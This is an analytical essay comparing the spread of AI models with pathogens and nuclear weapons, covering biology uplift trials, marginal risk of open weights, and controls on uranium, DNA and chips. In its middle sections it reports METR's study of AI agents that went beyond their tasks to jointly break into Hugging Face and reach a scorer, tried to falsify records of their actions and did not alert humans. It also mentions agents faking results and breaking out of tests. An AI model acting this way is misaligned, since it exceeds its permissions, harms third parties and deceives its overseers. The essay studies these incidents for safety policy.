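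The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 experts and 30 "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction) taken before the results. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect on beginners, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

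People with language models did slightly better on other measures. They did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full group. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the people with models completed the step. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

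Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching. The models also got important details wrong, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. The researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But the trial may also understate what models can do. The participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with models never gave one a photograph of their work. The models are also now more than a year old, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared.

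### Computer tasks and skilled users

Language models help novices much more when the work happens on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet had also attempted four of the problem sets, and the novices with models outperformed them on three. Almost 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

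The models in that study date from about the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 is more likely to come from the kind of work than from progress in AI. Test scores had already suggested that models knew a great deal. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Such scores poorly predicted what a beginner could do at a laboratory bench with a model's help.

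Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. In those cases the novice was the limiting factor, so a more skilled user, or an agent that needs less help from its user, might get better results from the same model.

There is some evidence of this for skilled users. OpenAI describes an experiment with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio in which GPT-5 suggested changes to a harmless laboratory procedure and revised its suggestions over several rounds of results. This is a developer's account of its own product, and improving one procedure is far from making a weapon. But Aum's scientists were more like professional biologists than like the undergraduates in the trial, so the trial does not show how much a model would have helped a group like theirs.

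### How many targets AI has

David Manheim's main objection to comparing AI with pathogens is that they attack different things. A pathogen attacks its hosts' bodies, which hardly change from year to year, have evolved defences over a very long time, and are increasingly well understood by doctors. AI has an almost unlimited range of targets, including bodies, computers, infrastructure, the economy, courts and governments. Few of these systems are robust, and they can fail in many ways.

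More targets make it easier to find a weak one, just as more attackers make it more likely that one will defeat a safeguard. If each of 100 targets has an independent 1% chance of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is about 63%. Defenders have to spread their effort over all 100, and may not even have listed them.

But this calculation covers only the chance of some harm, not its size. The open target might be just a payroll system. A virus attacks only one kind of target, people, but there are about eight billion of them. The World Health Organization estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic led to about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

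People also have an almost unlimited range of targets, since a criminal can hack a bank, bribe a judge or cut a cable. A wide choice of targets distinguishes AI from viruses, but not from the dangers that police and security services already face. AI could be more dangerous than human attackers because many copies can work quickly and cheaply, perhaps on several systems that depend on one another. If an attack on the electricity supply also stops water pumps and hospitals, the failures make each other worse, which would not happen with a hundred unrelated break-ins. A wide choice of targets by itself mostly gives an attacker more options, but it becomes more dangerous when the attacker can reach many targets at once or when the targets are linked.

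Manheim's other objections are about preparation. Countries have rules for reporting diseases, known organisations that receive the reports, and established ways to handle pathogens safely. When he wrote, AI had no equivalent, and he thought that at most a few thousand people worked on managing its risks. This is a good reason not to assume that somebody will respond to an AI emergency the way health officials respond to an outbreak. But these objections are about institutions rather than AI itself, and governments have since begun to build some of what he found missing. Manheim accepts that the comparison can still be useful to people who keep its limits in mind.

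### Marginal risk

Criminals could attack most of these targets before AI existed. To judge a release, one therefore has to ask how much it adds:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to open-weight models. In their method, the analyst first specifies a threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, and then describes the existing risk and defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain.

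They assessed marginal risk in two cases. The risk from AI that finds software flaws looked low in early 2024, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use AI to find the same flaws first. The risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already fake such pictures with editing software, but open image models made it much easier for those without skill, and there was already clear evidence of harm. Some of these models run on a phone, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

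Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis in six too incomplete to show an increased risk, though they don't claim that those studies were wrong. In biology, for example, a study might find that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without checking whether the same information is on the internet. The novice trial avoids this mistake because its control group had internet access.

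How much an open model adds depends on the baseline. It may let people do much more than they could with a search engine, but nothing more than they could with another open model they have already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only copies abilities people can already get cheaply, but says that most evaluations still don't systematically make this comparison. It adds that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm may follow, since users can train the model further. It also says that leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

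A moving baseline can also hide a large total. Suppose that each of ten releases makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the release before it did. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, but together the releases multiply the chance of success by

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

Marginal risk is still the right measure for one developer's decision. A government deciding on all ten releases should compare the world after the tenth with the world before the first.

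The method assumes that people can name the threat in advance and estimate the present risk. It covers only deliberate misuse, and the paper acknowledges that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. The low estimate for software flaws also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Those assumptions were reasonable in early 2024 but need checking again now that agents can carry out a long intrusion largely by themselves. The method doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack, because no person set out to misuse the model.

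### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts with a danger that nobody has yet met. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

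In Bostrom's story, where nuclear weapons are easy to make, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stay silent without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, that makes people curious, and scientists abroad make the same discovery anyway. Once a few cities have been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but they could never find them all. Bostrom concludes that people were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

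He calls a technology of this kind a "Type-1 vulnerability". It is so destructive and so easy to use that a few people would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it, which he defines as harm at least as bad as the death of about 15% of the world's population. The argument also assumes that states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, that no protection is available, and that there is an "apocalyptic residual" of people who would cause such destruction even if they would suffer greatly themselves.

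An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions interact. If one person in ten million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, that is about 800 people in a world of eight billion. If all of them can make the weapon, disaster is nearly certain. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of obtaining the materials and getting every step right, the expected number of successes is 0.008. Most of the safety in the second case comes from the difficulty of the work, and hardly any from people's good intentions.

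Bostrom leaves it open whether any such technology exists, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that none does. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to people who claim that small groups are already becoming able to do more damage. He says he has yet to see a data series that shows this for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that rules designed around extreme cases will be bad rules. His point about data is a fair challenge to claims about a trend, but past data could not have ruled out Bostrom's scenario in 1933, because an easily made bomb would have appeared all at once.

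No AI model makes mass destruction as easy as it is in Bostrom's story of "easy nukes". Someone who wants to use one to make a biological weapon still needs materials and skill, and the novice trial suggests that lack of skill was still a serious obstacle in 2025. Digital attacks need no special materials, so they are closer to the ease Bostrom describes, but so far they have been far less destructive than a nuclear bomb.

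The thought experiment also shows how marginal risk can mislead. The first person to publish the recipe for an easily made bomb would add an enormous risk, and the second would add almost none. An analyst who looked only at the second publication would correctly call its marginal risk low, even though the world's cities were about to be destroyed.

### Who gains from a release

Research on dangerous viruses can lead to vaccines, but that benefit comes from studying them in the laboratory. Nobody benefits when a virus escapes, so there is no reason to allow an escape that could easily be prevented.

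Publishing a model's weights benefits many people. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Developers can adapt it to languages and tasks that its makers neglected, and decide for themselves what it should refuse. Researchers can look inside it and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices. Everybody who downloaded one avoided that cost, whether their purposes were good or bad.

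They say these benefits have limits. Some kinds of research also require the training data, which developers of open models often don't release. These developers also learn less about how people use their models, and competition between models doesn't make the chip industry less concentrated.

The benefits of a release, like its risks, should be measured against what people can already do with hosted models or older open ones. A model that is barely better than these may add little risk or benefit, while one that is far better may add a lot of both. The marginal-risk method offers no way to weigh the added benefits against the added risks, as its authors say. Simply summing them is also unsatisfactory, because the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed.

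Prevention therefore involves a different trade-off for weights than for viruses. Stopping every escape of smallpox takes almost nothing from the public, but stopping every release of weights would deprive many people who have done no harm of something useful. This trade-off applies much more to publication than to theft, since a thief who keeps a stolen model secret shares few of its benefits. It doesn't apply to an agent that breaks out of a test. Nobody outside OpenAI gained from the attack on Hugging Face, so preventing such an attack is much more like preventing the escape of a virus.

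### Selection and planning

A virus gets past an obstacle by selection, as the weakened polio virus does when it regains its ability to paralyse. Selection acts only on changes that have already occurred, and it can't preserve a change that slows the virus's spread now for the sake of a later benefit. An AI agent can consider several approaches before trying any of them, and can accept a loss now for an expected gain.

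METR found many examples of this on the agents' message board. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tests, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those with little of their computing budget left. When one agent reproduced a way into Hugging Face and posted it, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and began using it. They only had to read about the improvement, whereas a virus would need many generations to spread one so widely.

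An agent that plans can also act on a false belief, whereas selection adapts a virus only to obstacles that exist. The agents spent days trying to get around a check on their methods that OpenAI had never installed. They also prepared for a wave of system resets that one of them had predicted from very little data and that did not happen. Because an agent's behaviour depends on its beliefs as well as its surroundings, knowing only the surroundings may not be enough to predict it.

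Unlike a virus, an AI agent can sometimes be talked out of causing harm. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent dropped the idea. Their scruples were selective, since both were using a computer that agents had broken into, but they did prevent the email.

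### What the agents' motives show

METR inferred the motives mostly from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. It looked at 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 said they wanted to understand or reach the scorer, 89 said they wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. An agent could give more than one reason.

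Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but more than 90% of those already established on the board joined in. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

These findings show that agents can do serious harm to reach a trivial goal, even when they recognise that they should not. They don't show that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face, or that they wanted freedom or power for its own sake. They are also weak evidence that the agents would have stopped at something worse, because METR's investigation did not cover how they would behave in other circumstances. The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group has fairly ordinary explanations.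 Many of the volunteers believed they had already lost their own chance of a good score, and a researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

The method has weaknesses. There was far too much text for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through it, and the investigators did not have time to check the list of motives in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Written reasoning may also omit some of the causes of a model's behavior. It is stronger evidence in this case because the agents tried to falsify records of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning.

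A complete list of the agents' reasons would still not explain why training produced agents that acted on them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

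The cause of the attack matters for predicting the next incident. If the agents attacked Hugging Face because their tasks were impossible, giving agents solvable tasks should prevent most attacks of this kind. If training had made them persist at every task, they might do something similar whenever ordinary work became difficult. Researchers could begin to separate the two explanations by running the same model on solvable and unsolvable tasks, but METR could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

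## Controlling fissile material, synthetic DNA and computer chips

Building a nuclear bomb requires uranium or plutonium, making a virus from its genome sequence requires synthetic DNA, and running an AI model requires chips. Governments that can't stop people from copying information can still try to control the physical things needed to use it. They have done this with nuclear material since the 1950s, and the United States has tried something similar with advanced AI chips since 2022. Checks on synthetic DNA are mostly voluntary.

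### Counting uranium and plutonium

Uranium ore is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bombs use. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to about 90% for a weapon. Even a plant that wasted nothing would need about 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to obtain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it, and a reprocessing plant must separate it from the spent fuel. Few countries have either kind of plant, so inspectors know where to concentrate.

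Most of the inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. As Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains, they visit power plants and research reactors in states without nuclear weapons, to make sure that nobody diverts material to military use. They reckon in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses along the way:

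- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235
- 8 kg of plutonium

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and some critics argue that a skilled designer would need much less. The figures are therefore a working rule for inspectors rather than a physical minimum.

Inspectors check a plant's books much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

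material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely exactly zero, because no measurement is perfect. Inspectors can count sealed fuel rods, but accounting for material is harder at a plant that dissolves fuel in acid. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would come to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also relies on seals, cameras and frequent visits. It aims to notice the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, since turning it into a bomb might take only weeks.

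These safeguards cover only the sites that a state declares. Iraq had a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up rules that give inspectors more access, but the rules apply only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted them.

### Why most states did not build the bomb

Good accounting of fissile material only partly explains why just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, argues in the magazine Asterisk that most other countries weighed the pros and cons of having them and decided against it.

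Nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than forecasters expected. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. A secret study behind his warning named eight likely candidates. Four of them, China, India, Israel and South Africa, did build weapons. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not, though they were rich industrial countries and probably could have. After India's test in 1974, the CIA identified ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have since built them, and South Africa later gave its weapons up.

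Robichaud gives several reasons why nuclear weapons did not spread further. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that went without the bomb. Countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on what they would sell and under what conditions. States that cheated risked sanctions or even attack, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the growth of a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered most. At first the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak and France and China stayed out of it, but it now has 191 members, most of which see little use in nuclear weapons.

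Governments' choice not to build nuclear weapons is hard to separate from the scarcity of fissile material. A government considering a bomb in 1970 faced the price of an enrichment plant, years of work and a fair chance of being caught. If bombs had been cheap and easy to hide, governments would have had less reason to trust their neighbours' promises, and more of them might have built one as a precaution. Controlling the material made cheating slower and riskier, which made restraint easier to maintain.

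Nuclear restraint also has to cover far fewer parties. Nine of about 195 countries have nuclear weapons, which is just under 5%, and people rightly count that as a success. If a million people had a copy of a dangerous AI model and 5% of them ignored a norm against misusing it, that would be 50,000 people. A norm has a better chance among the few companies that train leading models, and Robichaud hopes for one against deploying systems that have clear routes to misuse or could escape human control. But a company or country that gave up advanced AI would lose much of the technology's benefit, whereas Sweden could give up nuclear weapons and keep its reactors.

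### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialised companies, which build it letter by letter from a sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory with a reason to want the DNA.

DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 letters. An order for synthetic DNA that matches a dangerous virus over that length almost never does so by chance. False alarms arise because harmless organisms share long stretches of DNA with dangerous relatives, and someone then has to judge which organism's DNA the customer wants.

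Screening therefore works differently from nuclear safeguards. The danger of uranium depends on its quantity and enrichment, but the danger of DNA depends on the order of its letters, so an inspector would learn nothing by weighing the chemicals, which are cheap and common. The supplier, however, has to read the sequence to make the DNA, so it always has the chance to spot a dangerous one.

Not every supplier of synthetic DNA screens its orders. Several large companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen, but membership is voluntary. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 an executive order called for revising or replacing that policy. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested suppliers' screening, with the FBI's approval, by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza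 virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them. The fragments went to a genuine research organisation, so the result is weaker evidence of how the suppliers would have treated an unknown customer.

Technology is making synthetic DNA harder to screen. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that many of the sequences got past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Some laboratories now own desktop machines that make short pieces of DNA. They may no longer need an outside supplier, which would have checked the order, so the sequences may go unscreened unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

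### The case for controlling chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to control than data, algorithms and skilled people, the other things AI development needs. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but two people can't use the same computing power at the same time, and whoever has the chip can shut others out by unplugging it. Chip performance can also be measured, so officials can set numerical limits.

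Very few companies can make the best computer chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia designs most of the chips that data centres use for AI. By comparison, Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear exporters' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

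Training a leading model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. Lawmakers often draw the line for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. The training would then take

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

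or about 2.9 million days on one chip. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need about 29,000 chips. They would fill some 3,600 servers and draw nearly 40 megawatts before cooling.

Nuclear inspectors calculate a state's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. If officials knew how many chips a country or company had, they could similarly estimate how soon it might train a model of a given size. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting this information through an international register of AI chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large training runs. They also discuss chips with built-in limits on how many other chips they can connect to. These ideas are sketches more than proposals, and the paper's 19 contributors disagree about which would be desirable.

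### Where chips differ from uranium

As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like uranium itself. It processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. A smuggled chip can train one model after another until it wears out or becomes obsolete, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium.

Chips also give off no radiation. Nuclear inspectors can measure radiation to confirm that a container holds what its label claims, and border guards have detectors, though these can miss highly enriched uranium, which is only weakly radioactive and can be shielded with lead. An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, travels in an ordinary crate, and looks much like any other server apart from its part numbers.

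A more serious difficulty is that chips have many peaceful uses. Uranium enriched to 90% has few, so an inspector who finds it in an unexpected place has good reason to worry. The same AI chips can forecast the weather, choose advertisements or train a model to break into computers. A cloud company can easily see how much computing a customer uses, but it can't always tell what the computing is for without intruding on the customer's business. Robichaud adds that IAEA inspectors know which activities are dangerous and how to monitor them, whereas people don't yet agree on which AI activities are unsafe.

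| | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is hard to get | Few plants can make it | Mainly because suppliers may refuse | Few companies can make them |
| What an official or supplier can check | Amount and enrichment | Sequence and customer | Number, speed and customer, but often not the purpose |
| What gets around the control | A secret plant | A supplier that does not screen, or a desktop machine | Published weights, smuggling, more efficient training |

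Published weights are the largest gap in chip controls, because anyone who has them can use the model without the 29,000 chips needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that developers need strong security for their weights, and that governments should act before the weights of dangerous models are widely available. Chip controls also do little about small, specialised models, such as those biologists use to study proteins, because they need few chips.

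### American chip rules in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just below the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply any company headquartered in China or certain other countries, wherever the chips were going.

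National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, partly to serve these customers.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, moved to stop this. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre gives companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each value it works on.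 An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 of them.

The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs permission if it starts renting more than the allowed amount to a Chinese company. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence as well, because BIS thinks chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere.

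In practice, the rule makes chip exporters act a little like DNA suppliers. BIS expects them to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and who ultimately owns those customers. Because the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, somebody also has to establish what the chips are used for, which is what cloud companies find hardest to check.

It's not yet clear how well the rule will stand up. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes this reversal, and also that BIS had supported a bill in Congress to give it the necessary power. A company could use both facts to challenge the rule in court. Commercial aims also work against controls on chips, to a degree that is hard to imagine with enriched uranium.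 In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

### How a fixed threshold wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a task first takes C operations to train for, and the requirement falls by a factor of f each year, then after t years it takes

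C ÷ fᵗ

Suppose that a worrying ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, then after three years it is

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴

and if it falls sixfold a year, it is

10²⁶ ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²³

Nobody knows the true rate precisely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A sixfold annual fall is slightly outside this range, but the estimate used models released up to 2023 and captures little of the gains from newer methods such as reinforcement learning. On the other hand, the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell only about 2.3-fold a year between 2019 and 2024, even though chips also became cheaper. There may be no single rate, since the computing needed probably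 falls much faster for some abilities than for others.

The uncertainty makes a big difference to what the new American limit can achieve. At the same 40% efficiency, 750 H100 chips do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table shows how long they would need to train for the ability in the example:

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Operations needed after three years | Time on 750 H100 chips |
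|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10.6 years |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 5 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 18 days |

A limit that rules out such a project today could therefore allow it within three years. Better training methods would help a customer get around the limit, but faster chips would not, because BIS counts performance and not the number of chips.

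Officials could keep lowering the limit, but in the threefold case they would have to cut it to the equivalent of 28 chips within three years, and many university departments have that many. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least once a year and leaving small-scale computing alone. They accept that many risky abilities will therefore eventually be within reach of people whose computing nobody controls. In their view, chip controls mostly affect when a capability spreads and who gets it first, and society has to use the delay to prepare defences.

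The limit is also aimed more at training than at use. With 750 chips, a customer could fill more than 90 servers of the kind that can run Mistral's Large 4. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model could do a great deal with those servers without a licence.

### Encryption in the 1990s

Governments have also tried to control software. Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it without permission was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him.

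The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1994 the State Department let an engineer export a cryptography textbook but not a floppy disk containing code printed in the same book. MIT Press published the source code of Zimmermann's program as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a printed edition of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

Companies could generally export weak encryption with 40-bit keys, which have 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with about 120 workstations and two larger machines. By early 1997 a student at Berkeley needed three and a half hours, using about 250 computers. Progress in computing undermined this fixed limit too, but by making the permitted product useless rather than by making the forbidden one easier to obtain. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000,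 but in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which those sites still supported.

The encryption rules are a discouraging precedent for controls on AI models, but the two technologies differ in important ways. Encryption code fits in a book, while the weights of Large 4 would fill about 350 million pages. More importantly, a competent programmer anywhere could write an encryption program from the published mathematics, so the controls had little chance of keeping the capability within the country. Rebuilding a leading AI model from published research also requires a great many chips. A rule that helped to keep unpublished weights secret could therefore slow the spread of the capability, at least until a rival trained an equivalent model. Once the weights are public, controlling them is much like controlling encryption code.

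### Rules on model weights

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with exceptions for close allies, and for the first time it put export controls on model weights. These controls covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only if the developer had not published the weights. Because foreign users could already download the best open-weight models, the rule also exempted unpublished models that were less powerful than those, so its scope depended on what other companies published.

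BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The chip rule of November 2026 formally repealed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this repeal removed the control on weights.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

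The order took effect quickly because the models were hosted, so nobody had to find copies, and because the company had strong reasons to obey. It would have achieved very little against an open-weight model. The order also cut off American customers, whom it was never meant to affect. Its legal basis is debatable, like that of the chip rule, because a customer who uses a hosted model receives answers but no weights cross the border.

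### The argument over nonproliferation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose borrowing from nuclear nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors. According to Hatz, they want to secure chips and model weights and to use technical measures against misuse.

The guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) rejects the whole approach. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control an input that nobody else can get, and argues that AI has no such input. People already smuggle advanced chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own. The commentary adds that even one old nuclear bomb transforms a country's position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

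The claim about inputs is too strong when applied to training, because a manufacturer can refuse to sell chips and nobody can download them. The commentary is more convincing when it argues that some chips get past the controls and that the controls won't last. But Sastry and colleagues say much the same about their own proposals, and *AI Frontiers* accepts that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. The two sides disagree more about how much that delay is worth than about what chip controls can do.

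The usefulness of chip controls depends on the danger. In a contest between states, being ahead matters most, and controls on the newest chips might keep a rival a year or two behind even while both sides advance. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon only needs a model that is good enough for the job, even if better ones exist. As the computing requirement falls, more people will be able to train or run such a model. Chip controls are therefore better suited to great-power rivalry than to keeping AI from rogue actors, the purpose for which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang invoke nonproliferation.

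Rivalry also makes it hard to turn chip controls into anything like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping anyone else from getting the bomb. The American chip rules are aimed at the other leading AI power, which has no obvious reason to help enforce them. Countries outside both camps may also resent chip controls. Critics have long complained that the nuclear regime divides the world into haves and have-nots, and a club of chip-producing states could create a similar divide.

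*AI Frontiers* favors building on existing standards bodies, such as those for medicines and civil aviation. These bodies have a good record, but they regulate things that officials can find and withdraw, such as aircraft. No regulator can withdraw a file that people have already downloaded.

Klyman and Piliero would focus more on how states behave than on what they possess. The United States and China can't stop each other from learning to carry out cyberattacks, but in 2015 their presidents promised not to use them to steal intellectual property. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also suggest advance notice of large training runs, modelled on a Cold War agreement under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres.

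Promises of this kind don't bind individual criminals, but Klyman and Piliero also draw on the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. If a government were internationally responsible for a catastrophe caused by one of its companies' models, it would have a strong reason to examine such models before anyone published them.

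## Recall and defence after release

Controls on chips and DNA can slow the spread of dangerous technologies, but some are released anyway. People can then try to destroy every copy, switch off the copies they can reach, or protect whatever the copies might harm. Health workers eliminated smallpox everywhere outside laboratories, but nobody can eliminate every copy of a published AI model, so safety from open-weight models depends largely on how quickly people can strengthen their defences.

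### How smallpox ended

Smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against the disease. The last natural case occurred ten years later, and the organisation declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

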